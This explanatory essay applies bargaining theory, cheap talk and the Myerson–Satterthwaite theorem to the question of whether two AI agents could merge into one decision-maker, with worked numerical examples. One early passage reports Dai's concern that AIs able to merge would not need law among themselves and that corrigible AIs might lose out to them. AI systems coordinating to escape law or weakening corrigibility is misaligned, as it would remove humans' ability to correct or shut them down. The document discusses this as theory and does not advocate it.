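# Private information and unverifiable commitments as obstacles to AI agents merging

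## What would it take for two AI agents to become one?

Two AI agents merge when they hand their resources to one decision-maker, new or modified, that pursues an agreed compromise between their goals. Merging interests people who think about a future with many powerful AI systems, because separate agents with different goals usually lose something by duplicating work, haggling, policing each other's promises and sometimes fighting. A single decision-maker would avoid most of these losses. It is less clear whether two agents could merge, since each knows things the other does not, and neither may be able to show that it will keep its word. Most of the theory about these two problems comes from economists and political scientists, who studied them in traders and states well before anyone applied them to software.

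That theory describes an agent's goals by a *utility function*, a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent that is unsure what its actions will lead to picks the action with the highest expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by each outcome's probability. Different agents' numbers have no common unit, so a 6 for one agent and a 6 for another do not mean that the two care equally.

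Suppose an AI called A wants wetland and an AI called B wants sites for computing. B owns a northern plot, worth 6 to A as wetland but only 2 to B as a computing site. A owns a southern plot, worth 3 to A as wetland and 4 to B as a computing site. If they reach no agreement, each develops its own plot, so A gets 3 and B gets 2. These values are their *outside options*. If they exchange plots, A gets 6 and B gets 4. An arrangement is *efficient* when no alternative would make one agent better off and neither worse off, so keeping their own plots is inefficient here.

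Suppose A has surveyed the ground and B has not. The survey's findings are A's *private information*, and economists call them A's *type*. When agents have types, the demanding standard is *ex post* efficiency, which means that no other outcome would make one agent better off and none worse off, given everything the agents know between them. If the agents hand over their plots at different times, the one that goes first needs a *commitment* from its partner, meaning a restriction on the partner's future behaviour that others can rely on.

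### Dai's proposal

In *trade or merge?*, a message to the SL4 mailing list, Wei Dai (2008) considered two corporations that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each has information the other lacks. If they merge, they save some of those costs but take on agency costs, the losses that owners bear when managers and employees pursue their own goals. He suggested that two AIs face the same choice, but that the costs of trading and merging are different for them.

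In Dai's version, the AIs agree on a weighted average of their two utility functions and jointly build a third AI, called a *successor*, that will try to maximise it. Each checks during construction that the successor really has that aim, and then both transfer all their physical assets and information to it. This reduces agency costs. Shareholders have to watch managers for as long as the firm exists, whereas the AIs need to check the successor only once, because its own utility function is the compromise and it has no separate ends to pursue. Dai also thought this check much easier than establishing what code an existing AI is running, a claim that needs its own examination.

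He added a variant for minds that cannot merge but can modify themselves. Each rewrites itself to maximise the same combined utility function, and the result should be as good as a merger if someone, such as a trusted third party, can verify and enforce the change. Merging might eventually lead a whole society of AIs to combine voluntarily into a *singleton*, one agent that makes all the decisions. Self-modification might stop at two groups, because nobody would be left to act as the third party.

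The comparison with trade is slightly too favourable to merging. Merging agents negotiate only once, rather than over every deal as traders do, but that negotiation fixes everything they will ever get from each other. A bad bargain therefore does more harm, and each side has more reason to fight over the weights. Inspecting the successor also shows only what it will maximise, not whether A has handed over everything it owns and knows.

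*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, which Dai posted in 2019, restated the idea that AIs will probably coordinate more easily and at greater scale than humans can, for example by combining their utility functions and becoming unified agents. Most of the post was about the consequences. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that people should mainly want future robots to be law-abiding, since robots that use the same law among themselves as with humans would respect human property. Dai replied that AIs able to merge would not need law to keep the peace among themselves. He also worried about safety methods that make an AI corrigible, meaning willing to let humans shut it down or change it. Such an AI apparently could not merge with one that is not corrigible in the same way, so it might lose out to AIs that can merge.

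Both texts treat an AI as having a utility function that can be averaged with others. Dai himself had argued against equating intelligence with optimisation. In 2008 he suggested, as a partial solution, that once an intelligence has satisfied any goals that do not fit that model, such as answering certain philosophical questions, its work on the remaining goals can count as optimisation.

### Why an efficient compromise looks like one agent

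The weighted average may seem an arbitrary choice of compromise. The two plots show why it is not.

| Use of the land | A's utility | B's utility | Sum at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each develops its own plot | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| They exchange plots | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Both plots become wetland | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Both plots go to computing | 0 | 6 | 6 |

No single agent in charge of both plots would choose the first row, whatever weights it gave A's and B's utility. To put computing on the northern plot, it would have to weight B's utility at least three times as heavily as A's, because it gives up 6 units of A's for 2 of B's. To leave the southern plot as wetland, it would have to weight B's utility at most three quarters as heavily as A's. The first row is wasteful because the two AIs give up A's utility on the plot where B gains less for each unit A loses, but not on the plot where B gains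 more. An exchange removes this waste, and it is the best choice for any agent that gives A's utility between one third and four thirds of the weight it gives B's.

The same reasoning covers any number of decisions. Let U_A and U_B stand for the two agents' expected utilities, and plot every pair (U_A, U_B) that some joint policy can deliver, including policies that randomise. Randomising between two policies reaches every point on the straight line between them, so the region has no dents. At any point on its outer edge one can therefore lay a straight line that touches the region without cutting into it, and the tilt of the line gives weights for which that point is best. Every efficient policy thus maximises

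w_A·U_A + w_B·U_B

for some non-negative weights w_A and w_B. The mathematics does not pick the weights. Turning both plots into wetland is efficient too, and it maximises the sum if A's weight is high enough, but B would never agree to it while its outside option is 2.

If the Pareto frontier is a straight line, two agents can't settle on an intermediate split by choosing how much weight their successor gives each one's utility. Suppose they have ten units of energy to divide, each worth 1 to whichever agent gets it, so their utilities add up to ten under every split. If the successor gives A's utility even slightly more weight, A gets all ten units, and if it favors B, B does. At exactly equal weights the successor is indifferent among all the splits, but if energy were even slightly harder to deliver to one agent, the other would get all of it. The standard solution is to bargain over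 a lottery instead. A fair coin decides whose utility the successor will weigh more heavily, so each agent expects five units before the toss. A sixty-forty bargain needs a biased coin. Both agents have to complete the transfer of their resources before the toss, because an agent that still holds its resources afterward can walk away if it loses.

A fixed weighted sum also assumes that the two agents assign the same probabilities. Dai proposed averaging their probabilities as well as their utilities, but *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) proved that averaging is not enough. When two agents with different beliefs build a machine to act for both, an efficient machine must calculate each agent's expected utility using that agent's own beliefs. It must also shift weight over time towards the agent whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes.

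A thinks a wet year is 80 per cent likely, and B thinks it is 20 per cent likely. Under the fair coin, each expects five of the ten units of energy. If they agree instead that A gets everything in a wet year and B gets everything in a dry one, each expects eight. In Critch's terms, the weights start equal, and a wet year multiplies A's by 0.8 and B's by 0.2, which leaves A with four times B's weight. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) compares this to settling a bet that each side expected to profit from because it trusted its own forecast. Sharing evidence would remove some of these disagreements, but those that come from different starting assumptions would remain, and a merged agent would have to incorporate them.

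### A test for acting as one

Two communicating systems act as one agent to the extent that their joint behaviour matches that of a single agent holding all their information. By this test, A and B count as two agents while each uses its own plot, because no single agent would use the land that way. They pass if they exchange plots, whether by merging into a successor or by honouring a contract, so merging is not required. The test also does not measure fairness. If A seized both plots and turned them into wetland, they would still pass, because some single agent would choose that outcome.

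Research on planning for teams of robots and programs gives the test some formal backing. The usual model is the partially observable Markov decision process, in which an agent acts step by step in an environment it only partly sees. *Scalable Planning and Learning for Multiagent POMDPs* (2014) relies on a 2002 result that if team members share all their observations without noise, penalty or delay, the problem reduces to that of one central controller that receives every observation and chooses every action. Without such sharing, the problem is far harder. *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions* (2024) classifies it as NEXP-complete, which means that no fast algorithm can solve its hardest cases, and it remains NEXP-complete when members can send messages but incur a penalty for doing so.

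Treating agents who can talk freely as one agent depends on an assumption in these models that every member of the team earns the same reward, so none has a reason to hold anything back. Agents with different goals may gain by misreporting, and if they do, the central controller doesn't receive the observations it needs.

People who count AI agents for other purposes use other criteria. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) ask whom the law should hold responsible. They distinguish "thin" identity, which ties each AI action to a human, from "thick" identity, which sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals. They illustrate thick identity with twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, the law must treat them as two, because punishing Anna will not deter Betty. But if each twin is happy whenever either gets what she wants, the law does better to treat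 them as one and punish both.

That is close to the single-agent test, but the two can differ. If an efficient contract binds A and B, they act as one but still have two sets of goals, and quite possibly two human owners whom a court would want to tell apart. Arbel and colleagues also warn that two instances of an AI may act alike while pursuing different goals. Similarly, a pair that has acted like a single agent so far may stop doing so when the stakes change.

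*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) discusses some other ways to take a census. Counting by hardware works poorly when one machine runs several models. Counting basic computations avoids the question of identity, but the total is hard to interpret.

### Agreeing on terms, and keeping to them

If separate agents waste so much, one would expect rational ones to find their way to a deal. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, put the same puzzle about states. War destroys things, so for any war there should be a settlement that both sides would have preferred beforehand. In his model two states dispute something worth 1 in total. State A would win a war with probability p, and fighting would cost the two sides c_A and c_B. War is then worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. If neither side likes gambling for its own sake, both prefer peace to war whenever A's share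 x satisfies

p − c_A < x < p + c_B.

The range of deals that both sides prefer to war is as wide as their combined cost of fighting, so a deal is possible whenever war costs anything. If two sides with even odds fight over $100 at a cost of $20 each, war is worth $30 to each, and both do better with any split from $31–$69 to $69–$31. The same argument applies to any outside option that wastes something, such as leaving two plots of land badly used.

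Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational parties might still fail to reach the deal. One is private information combined with an incentive to misrepresent it. If both states are certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 will satisfy them. Following the economist John Harsanyi, he held that fully rational parties with the same information would agree on the odds, so one side must know something the other does not. Since the two could tell each other what they know, an explanation of the war must also show why they don't, or why neither believes the other.

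The other reason is a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer some bargain to fighting, but at least one would have an incentive to break it later. Fearon explained preventive war this way. A declining state attacks a rising one because the rising state cannot commit to leaving its neighbour alone once it is strong. If it could, the change in power would not be enough to cause a war.

He thought a third candidate, disputes over indivisible things such as a throne, was weaker because parties can compensate each other, take turns or draw lots. He noted that Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argued that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. The coin toss over weights suggests why, since a lottery settles the matter only if the loser abides by it.

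Either obstacle can stop a merger on its own. Suppose A and B know everything about each other but cannot enforce agreements, and B must hand over the northern plot first. A could then keep both plots and collect 9 instead of the promised 6, so B refuses, and they stay at 3 and 2. Now suppose enforcement is perfect, but A says an outsider has offered it something worth 7 for its plot. A would then reject a plain exchange, which gives it only 6. If A also kept two fifths of the southern plot, A would get 7.2 and B 2.4, and both would be better off than with no deal. But B cannot tell whether the offer exists. If B agrees to these terms, A can gain by inventing an offer, but if B refuses and the offer is real, both lose. A successor that holds both plots from the start, with its weights already fixed, would remove A's temptation to keep both plots, but the agents would still have to agree on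 the weights before building it.

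## Why is free communication not enough?

B could ask A for details of the offer A claims to have, such as who made it and when it expires. A could answer at length, but it could write exactly the same answer if it had no offer. Economists call messages *cheap talk* when they are free to send and the listener cannot check them. A faster channel between the two AIs would carry more cheap talk without giving B more reason to believe it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with *verifiable disclosure*, where an agent can withhold information but cannot lie. Whether AIs can prove what they say is a separate question, and this example assumes that A and B cannot.

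### What cheap talk can carry

Cheap talk is still useful when the speaker and the listener want roughly the same thing. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how useful, using a model in which a sender knows a number, a receiver chooses an action, and the two disagree somewhat about which action is best for each number.

Suppose B controls a sluice and A knows how much water a wetland needs, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. B wants to release exactly that amount, while A wants 0.1 more. Each one's loss is proportional to the square of the difference between the amount released and the amount it wants. If B believed A's figure, A would overstate the need by 0.1. B would expect this and subtract 0.1, which would give A a reason to add 0.2, so B cannot believe an exact report.

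A can credibly tell B only whether the need is below or above 0.3. B releases the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". When the need is exactly 0.3, A wants 0.4, which is equally far from both amounts. A prefers 0.15 when the need is lower and 0.65 when it is higher, so it has no reason to lie. This is an *equilibrium* because neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour.

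In this version of the model, each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the gap between the two agents' ideals. With a gap of 0.01, A can distinguish seven ranges, and with a gap of 0.25 or more it can convey nothing. Sobel and Crawford proved that equilibria take this form for a wide class of preferences. Under some further assumptions, they showed that the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more alike, provided the two sides settle on the most informative equilibrium.

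More bandwidth would hardly help. Wolitzky (2024) shows in *Lecture 4* of a game theory course at MIT that a sender never needs more distinct messages than the receiver has possible responses, counting randomised ones. At the sluice, B has two responses, so one bit is enough, and a longer report would convey nothing more than that bit.

Extra rounds of conversation can help a little. Wolitzky describes a scheme that Krishna and Morgan published in 2004, which would work like this at the sluice. A first tells B whether the need is above 0.2. If it is, they hold a lottery, which A has a 5/9 chance of winning. If A wins, it also tells B whether the need is above 0.4. If A loses, B has to guess, and releases 0.6. An A that needs less than 0.2 would rather admit it than risk getting that much. The two can even run the lottery by talking: each names a number from 0 to 99 at the same moment, and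 they use the last two digits of the sum, which neither can bias alone. Both agents do better than with a single message, but B's average squared error falls by only about 3 per cent, from 0.0308 to 0.0300.

Talk works better when the speaker has no stake in the answer. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and is happy to sell the buyer either one. The seller gains nothing by lying about which is better, so the buyer believes the seller, and the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Two AIs planning a merger could probably settle many questions this way, such as which of A's machines are the most reliable. They would find it much harder to discuss anything that affects how they divide the gains, because each wants to appear to have a good outside option.

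### A merger that two agents can talk themselves out of

Suppose merging would give A and B 100 units of some resource to divide, and each cares only about how many units it expects to get. Each has an outside option of 20 or 60 units, which only it knows. If both have 60, they get a total of 120 by staying apart and should not merge. Otherwise they get a total of at most 80 apart, so merging is worthwhile.

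Under one natural rule, each agent reports its outside option, receives that amount out of the 100, and gets half of what is left.

| A reports | B reports | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| 60 | 20 | 70 | 30 |
| 60 | 60 | No merger: its outside option | No merger: its outside option |

Suppose A's outside option is 20, which makes A a "20-type", and B is equally likely to be a 20-type or a 60-type. If both are honest, A gets 50 or 30, an average of 40. If A claims 60 and B is honest, A gets 70 when B is a 20-type and only its outside option of 20 when B is a 60-type, an average of 45, so A lies. A 20-type B has the same incentive, and if both claim 60, they do not merge and get 20 each instead of 50.

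In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, the economist Roger Myerson (2007) used a very similar case, in which a seller values an object at $0 or $80 and a buyer values it at $20 or $100. A mediator proposes a price halfway between the values they report. If the buyer's two values are equally likely, a seller who values the object at $0 expects to gain $30 by reporting honestly and $45 by claiming $80.

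He also pointed out that both sides lying all the time is not an equilibrium, and the same is true of the merger. If A were sure that B would claim 60, A would do better to admit to 20 and take 30. In one equilibrium, A always claims 60 and B is always honest. In another, each 20-type lies a third of the time. A 20-type then expects about 36.7, less than the 40 it would get if both were honest, and the agents miss about a quarter of the mergers worth making.

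### Can a different split make honesty pay?

If the other agent is equally likely to be either type, a different split can remove the incentive to lie. The first rule gives too much to an agent that claims 60. Suppose that when the reports differ, the agent that reported 20 gets 35 and the other gets 65. An honest 20-type now expects 42.5, the average of 50 and 35. If it claims 60, it also expects 42.5, the average of 65 and 20, so it gains nothing by lying. A split of 36 and 64 would make honesty strictly better. A 60-type still gets more than 60 whenever it merges, and every worthwhile merger goes ahead.

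In economics, a *mechanism* is a set of rules that turns the agents' messages into an outcome and payments. This one is *incentive compatible* because it gives no agent a reason to misreport its type. It also meets the *participation constraint* because each agent, knowing its own type, expects to do at least as well as it would with its outside option.

These two requirements conflict once 20-types are common enough. Let p be the chance that an agent is a 20-type, and let L be what the agent that reported 20 gets when the reports differ. A 20-type is willing to be honest if

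50p + L(1 − p) ≥ (100 − L)p + 20(1 − p),

which simplifies to L ≥ 20 + 30p. A 60-type will join only if 100 − L is at least 60, so L can be at most 40. Both conditions can hold only if 20 + 30p ≤ 40, or p ≤ 2/3. When p is higher, a false claim of 60 is more likely to meet a partner that will pay for it and less likely to wreck the merger.

At p = 0.8, L would have to be at least 44 for a 20-type to have no reason to claim to be a 60-type. That leaves 56 for a 60-type, which would rather not merge and keep its 60. If L is 40, the 60-type is willing to merge, but a 20-type expects 48 if it is honest and 52 if it claims to be a 60-type.

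Perhaps a cleverer rule would work, one that treats A and B differently or moves payments around even when they do not merge. It would not, and the reason is that there are too few units to go round. Consider any rule under which the agents make every worthwhile merger and no others. A 60-type must expect at least 60. A 20-type that imitates it gets the same payments, and ends up 40 worse off only when there is no merger, which happens with probability 1 − p. To be honest, the 20-type must therefore expect at least 60 − 40(1 − p), or 52 when p is 0.8. On average the two agents together need

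2 × (0.8 × 52 + 0.2 × 60) = 107.2.

The agents have 100 units to divide in the 96 per cent of cases where they merge, and 120 between them in the other 4 per cent. The average is 100.8, which is 6.4 units less than they need. By the same calculation, there is a shortfall whenever p is above two thirds.

Haggling cannot solve this either, by an argument known as the *revelation principle*. Take any equilibrium of any procedure, with as many rounds of bluffing as the agents like. Myerson imagines a mediator who asks each agent for its type in confidence, works out what that agent would have said and done in the original procedure, and produces the same result. If an agent could gain by lying to the mediator, it could also have gained by bluffing differently in the original procedure, so the original behaviour would not have been an equilibrium. Whatever agents can achieve by bluffing, they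 can therefore also achieve under a rule that gives them no reason to lie. No such rule yields every worthwhile merger when p is 0.8, so haggling cannot do so either.

A and B can still get most of the gains if they are willing to lose some. Suppose that p = 0.8, and that they set L at 40 and merge with probability 6/7 when their reports differ. A 20-type then expects about 47.4 whether it lies or tells the truth. But when the reports differ, one time in seven they give up a merger that both know is worth making. They would then be tempted to reopen talks, and a 20-type that expects this has a reason to lie again. The rule therefore works only if they can commit to stop talking. Myerson avoids this problem in his sale example by assuming that anyone who makes a new offer after the mediator has spoken looks weak and soon has to concede all the gains.

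More communication can even do harm. The 35–65 split works at even odds only if each agent reports before it learns what the other has reported. If A is a 20-type and hears that B has reported 20, A can claim 60 and get 65 instead of the 50 it would get by reporting honestly. Myerson gives the same warning about his own mechanism, which depends on the traders speaking to the mediator separately.

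With two possible outside options, then, full efficiency is possible at some odds but not at others. In 1983, Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a stronger result for traders whose values can lie anywhere in a range.

### Honest agents have a different problem

Suppose A and B both want to maximize the total number of units they get between them. A false claim of 60 then moves units from one to the other, which neither cares about. If the partner really is a 60-type, the lie also stops a merger and cuts the total from 100 to 80, so neither has any reason to lie. Wolitzky states the general result that if the sender and the receiver want the same things, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything, and if their interests are exactly opposed, talking is no better than staying silent.

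Even honest agents have to exchange enough information to agree, and Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asked how much. In his framework N agents have M objectives, each a function that scores possible states of the world from 0 to 1. The agents start with different beliefs and different evidence, and they exchange messages until their estimates of every objective are probably within a tolerance ε of each other. They are perfectly rational, with unlimited computing power and a noiseless channel. Nayebi proved that in some cases any method of communicating needs at least on the order of

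M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits. For two agents with a thousand objectives and a tolerance of one thousandth, that comes to about 40,000 bits, or five kilobytes, times a constant that the formula leaves out. Two AIs would hardly notice this. The bound becomes serious when there are enormous numbers of objectives or agents, and Nayebi concludes that people should align AI systems to a short list of values, since encoding all human values would be intractable.

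A second bound is more worrying for a pair of agents. It applies to methods in which each bit shifts the odds only moderately and the agents begin by building a shared set of starting beliefs in a particular way. In the worst case, the amount of communication required also grows with the number of possible states multiplied by the distance between the agents' initial beliefs. A hundred yes-or-no facts allow about 10³⁰ states.

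The extra communication is unnecessary if the agents start from the same beliefs. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, an earlier version of the paper, cites a result by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson about two such agents. To bring their estimates within ε of each other with at most a δ chance of failure, they need only on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, however many states there are. If ε and δ are both a tenth, that is a thousand messages, again times a constant.

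Limits on computing power may matter more than limits on messages. For two agents with shared starting beliefs and very loose tolerances, Nayebi calculates that his procedure for imitating ideal reasoners could take far more steps than there are atoms in the universe. This is an upper bound for one procedure, so agents may need far fewer steps.

Agreement in this framework also means less than it does in bargaining, since two agents could have the same estimate of everything and still disagree over who gets 65 and who gets 35. The earlier version describes the agents as "motivated to cooperate", and the 2026 paper excludes strategic misreporting from its best case on the grounds that misreporting can only make agreement harder.

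In the merger example, each agent needs only one bit to report honestly whether its outside option is 20 or 60. Better hardware could send those two bits faster, but at p = 0.8 the agents would still be 6.4 units short of the amount needed to induce honesty.

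## What does the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem prove?

In the merger example, each outside option could take only two values. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that full efficiency is impossible when two traders' values can lie anywhere in overlapping ranges.

Myerson and Satterthwaite considered a single sale. Suppose A owns a plot of land that B may want, and B can pay in units of energy, which are worth the same to both. The plot is worth s units to A and b units to B. Each knows its own value and treats the other's as a random draw from a continuous range in which every value is possible. The draws are independent, so knowing s tells A nothing about b. The ranges overlap, so a sale is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not. Both traders care only about the average number of units they end up with, counting the plot at its value to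 them. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) relaxes this last assumption.

The theorem is that no procedure for settling the sale and the price meets all four of these conditions:

- It is ex post efficient. B gets the plot whenever b is greater than s, and A keeps it whenever s is greater than b.
- It is incentive compatible, in the sense that honesty is best on average if the other trader is honest too.
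- It is *budget balanced*. A receives exactly what B pays, with no outside subsidy.
- It meets the participation constraint for every type of both traders.

Any three of them can hold together. A fixed price gives neither trader a reason to lie, but it prevents worthwhile sales when both values are above the price or both are below it. Setting the price halfway between the two reported values would be efficient if the reports were true, but under that rule A would overstate its value and B would understate its own.

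Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker (2026) point out in *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* that an outside subsidy would also solve the problem. Whenever B reports a higher value than A, an outsider could charge B A's reported value and pay A B's reported value. A trader's report would then affect whether the sale happens but not the trader's own price, so neither could gain by lying. The outsider would lose b − s on every sale.

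The remaining way to get efficient trade is to force traders to take part. The economists d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet had already found efficient mechanisms that need no subsidy, but some types of trader expect to lose by joining them.

Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility result is stronger because they imposed weak conditions. William Vickrey had earlier proved a similar result for mechanisms in which honesty is best whatever the other trader does. Myerson and Satterthwaite required only that honesty be best on average, against an honest partner. They also allowed a trader to lose from a particular sale, as long as it expected, when it joined, to gain.

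### Why a cleverer procedure does not help

The revelation principle, which ruled out haggling as a remedy in the merger example, applies whether A and B exchange offers for a year, hire a mediator or send each other a million messages before naming a price.

Myerson and Satterthwaite therefore needed to check only mechanisms in which each trader honestly reports one number, its value. Two functions of these reports describe each mechanism: the probability of a sale and B's expected payment to A.

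The argument for the principle assumes a mediator that always follows its instructions, even after hearing both values. Real traders may not have one, but the assumption strengthens the result, because if traders cannot be fully efficient with a perfectly reliable mediator, they cannot be fully efficient without one.

### Why honesty costs more than the sale yields

Suppose each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If trade is efficient, B gets the plot whenever A's value is lower than B's value, b, which happens with probability b.

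Compare a B that values the plot at 0.6 with one that values it at 0.5. The 0.6-type could claim to be a 0.5-type. It would then get the plot half the time on the same terms, and enjoy it 0.1 more each time. To be honest, it must therefore expect at least 0.05 more than the 0.5-type does. But the 0.5-type could also claim to be a 0.6-type. It would get the plot 60 per cent of the time and enjoy it 0.1 less, so the 0.6-type can expect at most 0.06 more. Closer types give tighter limits. In the limit, B's expected gain must rise with its value at a rate equal to its chance of getting the plot. Adding up these increases from 0 gives

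U_B(b) = U_B(0) + b²/2,

where U_B(b) is the gain that a B with value b expects. The same reasoning applies to A, whose gain is larger the less it values its own plot:

U_A(s) = U_A(1) + (1 − s)²/2.

These equations hold whatever prices the mechanism sets, so changing the payments can raise or lower the payoffs of all of B's types, or all of A's, by the same amount, but cannot change the differences between types. The participation constraint prevents U_B(0) and U_A(1) from falling below zero.

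The average of b²/2 is 1/6, and so is the average of (1 − s)²/2, so the traders' expected gains must total at least 1/3. But a sale is worthwhile only half the time, and the buyer's value then exceeds the seller's by an average of 1/3, so trade yields only 1/6 on average. An outsider would have to supply the other 1/6.

The traders could try to cover the shortfall by each paying 1/12 in advance. B would then expect to lose and would refuse to join if its value were below about 0.41, as would A if its value were above about 0.59.

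For other distributions, let F_A(t) be the probability that A's value is below t, and F_B(t) the probability that B's is. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that the smallest sufficient subsidy is

∫ F_A(t) × [1 − F_B(t)] dt,

where t runs from B's lowest possible value to A's highest. The expression inside the integral is the chance that a price of t would suit both traders. When the ranges overlap, this chance is positive throughout the overlap, so the subsidy is too. If B's lowest value were above A's highest, the two could simply agree on a price in between, and nobody would need to subsidise them.

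The proof also depends on the ranges having no gaps. Myerson and Satterthwaite gave an example in which A's value is 1 or 4 and B's is 0 or 3, with even odds in each case. A sale is worthwhile only when A's value is 1 and B's is 3, and a fixed price of 2 produces exactly that sale. When types are this far apart, the limits on how much more one type must get than the next can be loose enough to cover the shortfall. Even a small probability density across both entire ranges would make full efficiency impossible again, but the loss could be tiny because a price of 2 would still produce nearly all the worthwhile sales.

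### The best mechanism for values between 0 and 1

Since the traders cannot complete every worthwhile sale without a subsidy, they have to give some up. The question is which ones.

Let g = b − s be the gap between the two values. A sale yields g, but it also makes honesty more expensive. If a B with value b gets the plot more often, every B with a higher value has more to gain by imitating it, and must receive more in order to stay honest. A fraction 1 − b of B's types have higher values. Similarly, a fraction s of A's types have lower values than the A that sells. The sale therefore adds 1 − b + s, or 1 − g, to what the traders must receive, and its net contribution to their budget is

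g − (1 − g) = 2g − 1.

Sales with a gap above 1/2 add to the budget, and those with a smaller gap subtract from it. The budget balances only if the average gap among completed sales is at least 1/2, but under efficient trade the average is 1/3.

The traders should give up the sales with the smallest gaps, because these produce the least gain and add the most to the deficit. If they complete every sale with a gap above some cut-off c, the average gap is c + (1 − c)/3, which equals 1/2 when c is 1/4. The best mechanism therefore transfers the plot only if B values it at least 1/4 more than A does. A sale happens with probability 9/32 instead of 1/2, so the traders give up 44 per cent of the worthwhile sales. The average total gain is 9/32 × 1/2 = 9/64, about 84 per cent of the 1/6 that efficient trade would produce.

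Letting the traders destroy some of B's payment to discourage lying would not help. Babaioff and colleagues explain that when values are independent, traders can replace any mechanism that destroys money with one that destroys none and leaves them at least as well off on average. This applies to mechanisms where honesty only has to be the best strategy on average, as in the theorem.

Fewer beneficial sales happen when the mediator wants a profit. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculated that if the traders could deal only through a broker, the broker would earn most by allowing a sale only when b − s is at least 1/2. B would pay s + 1/2, A would receive b − 1/2, and the broker would keep the difference.

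| Procedure | Chance of a sale | Average total gain | Share of efficient gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient trade, with an outside subsidy of 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best mechanism without a subsidy | 9/32 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 75% |
| A coin decides which trader makes a single final offer | 1/4 | 1/8 | 75% |
| Broker who maximises profit | 1/8 | 1/12, half of it the broker's | 50% |

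### A simple auction that reaches the limit

The best mechanism does not require a mediator who knows the theory. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) studies a rule under which the two traders submit sealed offers. If B's bid is at least as high as A's ask, B buys the plot. Otherwise A keeps it and nobody pays. In the version that Myerson and Satterthwaite examined, the price is the average of the two offers.

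Neither trader should simply offer its true value. If B bid honestly, an A with a value of 0 would do best to ask for 1/3, because the higher price would more than make up for the sales it lost. With values spread evenly from 0 to 1, Chatterjee and Samuelson found an equilibrium in which

A asks for (2/3)s + 1/4, and B bids (2/3)b + 1/12.

B's bids are then spread evenly from 1/12 to 3/4. If A raises its ask slightly, it gains half the increase on every sale that still goes through, which is worth (3/4 − ask)/2. It also loses the sales in which B's bid only just matched the old ask, each worth the ask minus s. A's best ask balances these two effects, which happens at (2/3)s + 1/4. The calculation for B is the mirror image.

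If A values the plot at 0.3, it asks for 0.45. If B values it at 0.6, it bids about 0.483, and they trade at about 0.467. But if B values it at 0.5, it bids about 0.417 and there is no sale, even though B values the plot 0.2 more than A does. In general, the bid reaches the ask exactly when b is at least s + 1/4. The auction therefore produces the same sales as the best mechanism, and no other bargaining procedure that the traders would willingly join can give them a higher average total gain.

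The auction also illustrates the revelation principle. A mediator could ask both traders for their values and, if the buyer's exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4, set the price at (s + b + 1/2)/3, the same price the auction would have produced. The traders can then report honestly because the formula already accounts for how they would have shaded their bids.

This is only one of the auction's equilibria. If A always asks for 1 and B always bids 0, they never trade, and neither can gain by changing only its own offer. In another equilibrium, each offers 1/2 whenever it would gain from trading at that price, which gives the same result as a fixed price. *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes two infinite families of equilibria for evenly spread values, with total gains ranging from the highest feasible amount down to zero. The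 paper calls this discouraging for practical use, unless bargainers stick to the linear strategies.

*The Sealed Bid Mechanism* reports that, across eight laboratory experiments, human subjects captured a large part of the available gains and their behaviour broadly fitted the linear equilibrium. This is encouraging, but other bargainers might not settle on the same strategies.

### Fully rational traders still lose

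The traders in the theorem know the rules and the distributions, calculate perfectly and predict each other's strategies correctly, so missed trades do not result from mistakes. If A asks for 0.45 and misses a sale to a B whose value is 0.5, its ask was still the right choice given what it knew. Before seeing B's bid, A could expect a lower ask to lose it more on the sales it was already likely to make than it would gain from extra ones.

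Errors can make the loss larger or smaller. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) replaced equilibrium with a model of people who reason only a step or two ahead. A level-1 trader assumes the other side's offers are completely random and chooses its best response. A level-2 trader assumes it faces a level-1 trader.

In the sealed-offer auction, level-1 traders are too optimistic about the other side's offers, and they ask too much or bid too little. With values spread evenly from 0 to 1, A asks for (2/3)s + 1/3 and B bids (2/3)b, so they trade only when b exceeds s by at least 1/2. Their average combined gain is 1/12, half the efficient gain.

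Level-2 traders expect a tough partner, so they make softer offers. Apart from some cases near the ends of the range, they trade whenever the gap is at least 1/6, and they get more than 90 per cent of the efficient gain, which is more than perfectly rational traders can get. But this depends on both being wrong about each other. If a level-2 A realised that B was also level-2, it would ask for more, and the extra gains would start to disappear.

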